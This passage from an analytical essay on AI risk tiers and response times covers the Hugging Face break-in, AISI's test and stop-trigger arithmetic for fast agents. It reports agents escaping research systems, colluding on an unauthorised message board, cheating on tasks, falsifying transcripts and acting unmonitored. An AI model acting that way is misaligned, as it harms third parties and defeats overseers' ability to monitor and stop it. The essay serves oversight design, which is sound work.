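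It is also hard to tell how much having two levels contributed to OpenAI's preparation. The company might have built safeguards even without a High level, because its customers and governments wanted them. Still, the lower level probably helped, at least with misuse. Astra's protections against misuse are recognisably the February ones with improvements, and OpenAI could hardly have built and tested them all from nothing in the 27 days between the first warning of Critical and the start of the release.

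Another developer may not have six months. The imaginary developer whose full response takes eight months would have been two months late. OpenAI defined its levels by what a model could do and did not space them to give a particular amount of warning, so the next two levels, or the same levels at another company, could be much closer together.

### Pauses that followed incidents

Only some of OpenAI's pauses came from its tiers. After the Hugging Face incident in July, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research systems. It fairly quickly restored a safer way to run code, then reviewed each task separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The warning about Astra came during the same period,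 so it is unclear from the record how much OpenAI would have paused for that alone.

Another incident led to the September pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training 11 days after pausing it.

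Astra had been on sale for over two weeks when this pause began, so the agents' discoveries suggest that OpenAI's research systems still had serious weaknesses after the company had declared its safeguards for Critical sufficient. However, the agents did not find an easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from the monitors.

Outsiders could check only part of the fixes. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

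OpenAI also shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Shelving a model is a stronger response than a short pause in training, because the company gives up sales of a nearly finished product. OpenAI says its pause in training also hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

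Reaching Critical does not by itself keep a model off the market. By 27 October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical cyber threshold and has the protections built for Astra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) puts its price at $1 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra. The Critical tier had at first covered one exceptional model, and within eight weeks it also included this cheap model for processing invoices.

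### More time in biology

OpenAI has had longer to prepare for the Critical level in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached High, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security. By 5 February 2026 it was treating its models as High in biology, and it had not designated any of them as Critical when it released Astra 210 days later.

For this field, OpenAI has numerical signs of how close the next level might be:

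| Test for Critical biological capability | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra, best reported score | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations change a protein's function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra did much better than its predecessor at hacking, but only slightly better on two of these three tests and no better on the third. A developer therefore needs a separate forecast for each risk. OpenAI stresses that the thresholds are preliminary, and it based some of them on a survey of 14 outside experts.

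OpenAI also began preparing for Critical while its scores were below these thresholds. It is developing four scenarios of how an expert might misuse a model to create a new biological threat. It has brought together 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders for a two-day workshop on the main obstacles such an expert would face and the safeguards that might be needed. This is a much better use of a warning than the late work on research security in the cyber case. However, the work is still at the planning stage, and OpenAI has not shown that the finished safeguards would be ready in time.

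Anthropic is in a similar position with chemical and biological weapons. In its 2026 system cards, it treats its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so nobody can yet say whether the time between the two levels will be long enough. Anthropic's record is also less informative than OpenAI's cyber record because Anthropic has not yet had to respond to a model at the upper level.

### A forecast that kept shrinking

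Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, show how quickly planning time can disappear. Like METR, AISI estimates time horizons, but for cyber tasks and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and the UK government published that figure. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

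Suppose a developer needs eight months to respond and estimates that its indicator doubles every eight months. It can then start its warning tier at 50% of the red line. If the indicator enters the tier in mid-November, the developer expects it to reach the red line in mid-July. If the true doubling time is 4.7 months, the indicator will reach it in early April. When the developer learns of the new estimate in mid-February, it has about seven weeks left instead of the five months it expected. To get the full eight months, it should have started the tier at 31%.

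A developer that relied on published figures would have found out even later. AISI made the February estimate internally and published it after testing the two models that exceeded the trend.

The 4.7-month estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found a slower doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, the developer could start its tier at 38%. Both doubling times are well below eight months, so the main conclusion is the same.

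The latest models' time horizons are harder to estimate because AISI has few tasks that are difficult enough. Only six take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, even though AISI limited how much text each model could process. Without this limit, the success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI does not know whether the two models' results reflect a faster trend or a single jump.

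A model can also improve between tests without a new release. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated network called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. A developer that tests only the first version of each model could therefore miss a later version crossing a threshold. However, AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, so a model that can attack them may still fail against a well-protected company.

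### Rules that changed near their thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their rules while capabilities were rising. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that if one developer pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead.

Anthropic's reason is serious, but it would have applied to the original pledge too, because competitors could always have continued while Anthropic paused. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it still applies when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage. A company that drops the promise as competition increases does so just when outsiders might need it. The best defence of the change is that a company should not leave in place a promise it no longer intends to keep, because governments and other developers may rely on it.

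Anthropic could have kept a narrower pledge, such as a promise to pause for up to three months while it sought an agreement with its competitors, and to publish its reasons if it then continued. This would have limited how far others could overtake it, and the decision would not have been left entirely to its own judgement.

Anthropic has since slowed down without the pledge. According to InfoCom, it delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. But a voluntary delay is less useful to outsiders than a pledge, because they cannot plan around it or object if it does not happen.

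OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, 11 days after warning that Astra might be Critical. It wanted the new version to bring together safeguards for training and deployment, and to reflect the capabilities of future models and the environments they work in. The timing invites suspicion because a company with a model at its highest threshold has a strong motive to move the threshold.

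There was also a dispute about who would apply the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains. If the report is right, the company reorganised the people who assess catastrophic risks shortly before one of their most important decisions.

### Correction or retreat?

OpenAI's changes that summer were mostly corrections. Its framework required safeguards during development only for models designated Critical, and none of the models in the Hugging Face incident had that designation. Researchers were running powerful models without the safeguards that OpenAI already used for customers. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would probably have prevented the incident. Extending monitoring to training and testing fixed this mistake, and waiting for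 a scheduled review would have prolonged the danger.

OpenAI also kept its old thresholds while it decided what to do about Astra. It designated the model Critical under the April 2025 framework, which still applied to GPT-6.1 Terra in late October. This weakens the suspicion that it announced the revision to get Astra released. The important question is whether the new version keeps the duty to halt development at Critical, because OpenAI now sells Critical models routinely and will be tempted to treat that level as normal.

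Anthropic's change is harder to defend, because it replaced a duty with an argument. One point in its favour is that Anthropic judges that its models have not reached CB-2, so the upper level for chemical and biological weapons had not yet forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. But Anthropic also makes that judgement itself, and it has left itself more freedom for when the judgement changes.

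A reasonable rule would let a company tighten its requirements at any time but delay any loosening until after the next model. During the delay, the company would publish what the old rule would have required and what it did. If the old rule would have caused a pause and the new one did not, regulators and the public could ask for the evidence that continuing was safe. This would have been only a small burden on Anthropic if the pledge was a mistake, and it would make a change made for convenience much easier to recognise.

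## Why do fast automated agents need earlier warning?

Capabilities usually take months to grow from a warning tier to a red line, so developers can plan their responses in weeks or months. Agents already at work can go from the first sign of trouble to serious harm in minutes. An organisation that uses them needs tiers based on what the agents are doing as well as on what the model can do, and some responses have to start automatically.

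### What agents change

A clerk who handles a customer request every five minutes makes about 100 decisions in a working day, and a supervisor can look through them the next morning. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, a supervisor would need 72 hours to check them.

Approval limits work badly when harm comes from many small acts. Suppose a company requires approval for any refund above £50. If 1,000 agents each pay a wrong refund of £20 every ten seconds, the company loses £100,000 in 50 seconds without any refund reaching the limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem over longer periods, in which a model that keeps working on a task has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When OpenAI's staff used such a model, they saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed.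 OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

Copies of a model can also share a fault. If each of 1,000 clerks had an independent 1% chance of misreading a new rule, about ten would misread it, and even 50 misreadings would be extremely unlikely. With 1,000 copies of one model, there might be a 1% chance that every copy misread the rule and a 99% chance that none did. The average is ten mistakes in both cases, but the agents could make 1,000 at once. Real agents fall between these extremes, because they have different tasks and their output is partly random.

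The risk from an agent can change even if its model stays the same. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked computer systems outside their task. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A capability threshold would put the model in the same tier either way. An organisation should therefore reassess its agents whenever it gives them a new tool, wider access or different instructions.

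### Harm during the response

The harm that agents do while an organisation is responding is:

harm during response = number of agents × actions per agent per second × harm per action × response time

This assumes that the agents keep acting at the same rate until they stop, and that each action does the same amount of harm.

Suppose a payments company has 1,000 agents that each release one bank transfer every ten seconds, or 100 a second in total. The company cannot recall these transfers. A faulty instruction then makes every agent send money to the wrong account. The company has decided it can tolerate at most 10,000 wrong transfers, and a program counts them as they happen.

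At 100 wrong transfers a second, the agents make another 3,500 after the trigger if the company can stop them automatically in 35 seconds. The company can therefore set the trigger as high as 6,500 and stay within the limit of 10,000. If a person has to decide, and needs 15 minutes to read the alert and find out what is happening, the agents make another 90,000, which is nine times the limit even if the alarm sounds at the first wrong transfer. The whole response has to take less than 100 seconds, so no single trigger leaves enough time for a person to decide.

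### Slowing the agents first

The company can give a person time by slowing the agents automatically before anyone decides whether to stop them. Suppose a warning tier starts at 1,800 wrong transfers, and within 35 seconds the system cuts the rate to 5 a second:

| Stage | Time | Transfers per second | Wrong transfers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tier | 18 seconds | 100 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
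| Slowdown takes effect | 35 seconds | 100 | 3,500 | 5,300 |
| A person decides | 15 minutes | 5 | 4,500 | 9,800 |
| Stop takes effect | 35 seconds | 5 | 175 | 9,975 |

The total stays just below 10,000. In general, the highest possible trigger is:

trigger = limit − full rate × slowing time − slow rate × (decision time + stopping time)

Here that is 10,000 − 3,500 − 4,675 = 1,825, so a trigger at 1,800 leaves a margin of 25 transfers. At the full rate, the agents would use up that margin in a quarter of a second. If the program took ten seconds to recognise a wrong transfer, the company would have to lower the trigger to 825. If it took more than about 18 seconds, no trigger would be low enough.

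The plan also depends on the number of agents. If the company doubled its agents to 2,000, they would make 7,000 wrong transfers while the slowdown took effect, and the old plan would fail wherever the trigger was set. The company would have to cut the rate to 3 a second, for example, and start the tier at 195. A manager who adds agents to clear a backlog might not realise that this affects a safety limit.

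The company also needs a backup in case the slowdown fails. If the agents are still sending 100 transfers a second after 35 seconds, the system should stop them. That would bring the total to 8,800, provided the stop does not depend on the equipment that failed. The system should also stop the agents if nobody has responded after 15 minutes.

A simpler plan would be to stop the agents automatically at 6,500 and let a person decide later whether to restart them. This is better when a sudden stop does little damage. Slowing the agents is more useful when people depend on the service, because if the alarm is false, the company can still use the remaining 5 transfers a second for wages and other urgent payments.

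### How quickly OpenAI can stop its agents

The 35-second figure in the example comes from Control Room, OpenAI's central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced the system on 9 November 2026, and IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that the company gave the same figure in its safety document of 18 November.

According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether each research job may continue. To handle the huge number of requests, the system stores recent answers for a short time, so a job can keep running briefly after someone cancels it. OpenAI says it is working to reduce this delay to zero.

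The 35 seconds starts when Control Room receives the order, so an organisation has to add the time it takes to detect the problem and decide to give the order. OpenAI's monitoring aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In the example, that hour would allow 360,000 wrong transfers, so carrying out the order in 35 seconds would make almost no difference to the total.

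The 30-minute rule is still good because the work stops unless someone can show that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if staff do not answer. But Control Room covers only the company's research systems, and it stops the model's output, so a program that an agent has already started might keep running. The organisation may also have to cut network access and cancel passwords.

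### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated systems caused this kind of harm long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost over $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old function. When the market opened, that server kept sending out trades for customer orders that had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

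Knight had a warning before trading began. From about 8 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the order software. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Acting on the first one would have given staff almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, the firm had about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at that limit would probably have prevented nearly all of the loss.

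The staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which brought back the old function on those as well. This is a reason to choose and rehearse an emergency response in advance, because people who have only minutes to find a fault may spread it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The agents were trying to do well in the test, and OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

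OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This is strong evidence that copies can fail together, although about 500 did not take part.

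Parts of the incident moved quickly. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in his summary that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. OpenAI reports that the agents gained administrator access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they could first run commands on one of Hugging Face's machines. They gained this access over a weekend, so a company that reviewed its alerts on Monday would have been too late.

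But the agents acted far more slowly than those in the payments example. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed over 17,000 events. Dubach adds up the daily totals to 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about three a minute. At that rate, the agents would have taken about 45 more actions while a person spent 15 minutes deciding what to do. Some of those actions might have been serious, and the agents were faster than average at times, but a prompt human response could have prevented most of the harm.

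OpenAI did not respond promptly because it did not know what was happening. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about separate suspicious activity on its own systems. It did not find evidence of a link to Hugging Face until 20 July, so a 35-second stop would not have helped during the nine days after the break-in began.

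### Warning signs before the break-in

OpenAI had several opportunities to notice the problem before 11 July:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What followed | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept using the board | 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | 14 |
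| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | Staff repaired the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new board | OpenAI did not discover this until after the attack | 3 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. As with the shuttle's O-rings, staff handled parts of the problem separately, and the people who could have stopped the work did not see the pattern.

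A simple tier could have connected the signs. For example, a company could stop a test after the first unauthorised internet access, and stop all similar tests after the second until someone outside the team approves a restart. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped the first test on 26 May. It might then have repaired one weakness and carried on, as it did on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. The rule for restarting would have mattered as much as the rule for stopping. For instance, it could have required OpenAI to have another team of agents try to get out before resuming the test.

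The number of messages between agents would have been a particularly good risk indicator. The agents should have exchanged none, so a trigger at the first message would have caused few false alarms. The first confirmed message on the new board came about 60 hours before the agents first obtained information from Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI would have had plenty of time, even if it had taken an hour to respond.

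Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate after it knew what to look for, so the monitoring may work less well against an unfamiliar problem.

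OpenAI could also have seen a trend during training. After the incident, it reviewed past records and found that one of the training runs behind the research model had produced more and more attempts to probe computer systems outside the task. Serious unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply. A monthly or weekly count would have shown this before the hacking test began.

Task difficulty was another clue. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. A company could watch agents more closely when they have been stuck for a long time, or stop them before they start looking for other ways to finish.

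An indicator is useful only if the agents cannot alter it. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were falsified. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use. Even so, a company should count actions in a separate system, such as the network equipment, rather than rely on the agents' own account.

Most of the dates before 7 July come from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their investigation does not independently check how staff handled the earlier warnings. More evidence may come from the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If that number is right, OpenAI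 had enough incidents to track them as an indicator. METR will also assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, had a similar problem two weeks later. On 28 July 2026, it noticed unusual amounts of data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

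AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, much faster than OpenAI had. But the activity had begun on 25 July, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, so detection took up to three days. AISI could therefore shorten its response far more by detecting incidents earlier than by stopping them faster. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

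The test also shows how behaviour that is rare in a single run becomes likely over many runs. If each run has an 8% chance of an unauthorised action, a tester who tries the agent once will probably see nothing wrong. After eight runs there is about an even chance of at least one, and after 50 runs the chance is over 98%. These figures assume that the runs are independent and equally risky, which they may not have been. A company that runs thousands of agents a day should expect to see behaviour that was rare in its tests.

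AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block malicious requests. This meant it could not use internet access itself as a warning sign, although OpenAI could have. A laboratory that needs to allow access could give its agents a list of permitted addresses and treat any attempt to reach another address as the start of a risk tier.

### Approval before irreversible actions

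A serious objection to these tiers is that a threshold is crossed only after agents have acted, and a single action may cause an intolerable loss. If an agent sends all the money in a company's account to a thief, it has made only one wrong transfer. No tier based on the number of wrong transfers could prevent that loss, however fast the company stopped the agent.

Counting earlier, less harmful events can give some warning of a serious one. At OpenAI, the unauthorised internet access and the messages came before the attack, and the company is now developing response levels for attempts to get round restrictions and for unauthorised cooperation between agents. But an agent might go straight to the harmful act, so actions that are both serious and irreversible need approval before the agent takes them.

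People can approve only a small share of what fast agents do. If each review took 30 seconds, the payments company would need 3,000 reviewers working at all times to approve 100 transfers a second. If it required approval only for the largest 1 in 10,000 transfers, one reviewer could handle each hour's 36 transfers in 18 minutes. The company would still need its count of smaller transfers, because 1,000 wrong payments of £50 do as much damage as one of £50,000.

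Another model can check many more actions than a person. In early tests on records from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer it uses for programming agents would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This is encouraging, but the agents in those records had no reviewer and might have acted differently with one.

Even an imperfect reviewer can give people more time. Suppose it blocks 90% of the wrong transfers, which leaves 10 a second. While a person takes 15 minutes to decide, 9,000 go through, and the 35-second stop adds 350. The company could start its response at 650 wrong transfers without slowing the agents first. This assumes the reviewer misses one wrong transfer in ten at random. If it shares the agents' fault, it may approve every wrong transfer. A reviewer built on a different model, or a fixed rule that compares each transfer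 with an invoice, would be less likely to fail in the same way.

The company may also be able to make transfers reversible by holding each one for 20 minutes before the money leaves. It could then cancel all the wrong ones, since the delay would cover the 15-minute decision and the 35-second stop and leave over four minutes for detection. This would be the best solution for payments that are not urgent, because the agents could keep working at full speed and nobody would have to approve each transfer.

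### The cost of slowing useful agents

Slowing the payments agents from 100 transfers a second to 5 for 15 minutes delays about 85,500 transfers. One false alarm a day would take about 1% of the company's capacity, a small loss for staying below its limit. One every hour would take about 24%, and managers would want to raise the trigger or switch the slowdown off. Before they do, the company should reduce the capacity lost to false alarms, for example by slowing only the group of agents that caused the alarm. That works only if the other groups do not have the same fault.

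For AI developers, the cost can be much higher. OpenAI says the stronger security it introduced after the Hugging Face incident has meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its later pauses added to this. But these losses came from trying to secure a large amount of work at once, after a failure. Stopping one hacking test in May or June to find out why its agents were exchanging messages would have delayed that test by perhaps a few days. A company that acts on every early sign will also stop some tests unnecessarily, but it could stop many tests for a few days each before losing nearly as much as OpenAI did from the summer's pauses.

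A slowdown often sets back one company and benefits another. Stopping its agents would have delayed OpenAI's research, but the break-in harmed Hugging Face. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore set its triggers too high. This is a good reason for a regulator or outside evaluator to review the triggers for agents that could harm other organisations.

Slowing agents down can also cause harm. An agent that repairs security weaknesses during an attack may need to act as fast as the attackers, and one that blocks stolen bank cards should not have to wait 15 minutes. The organisation should decide in advance which actions may continue at full speed in each tier, and give the agents that perform them only the access they need for that work. For instance, an agent that can block cards but cannot move money could safely keep running at full speed while the payments agents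 slow down.
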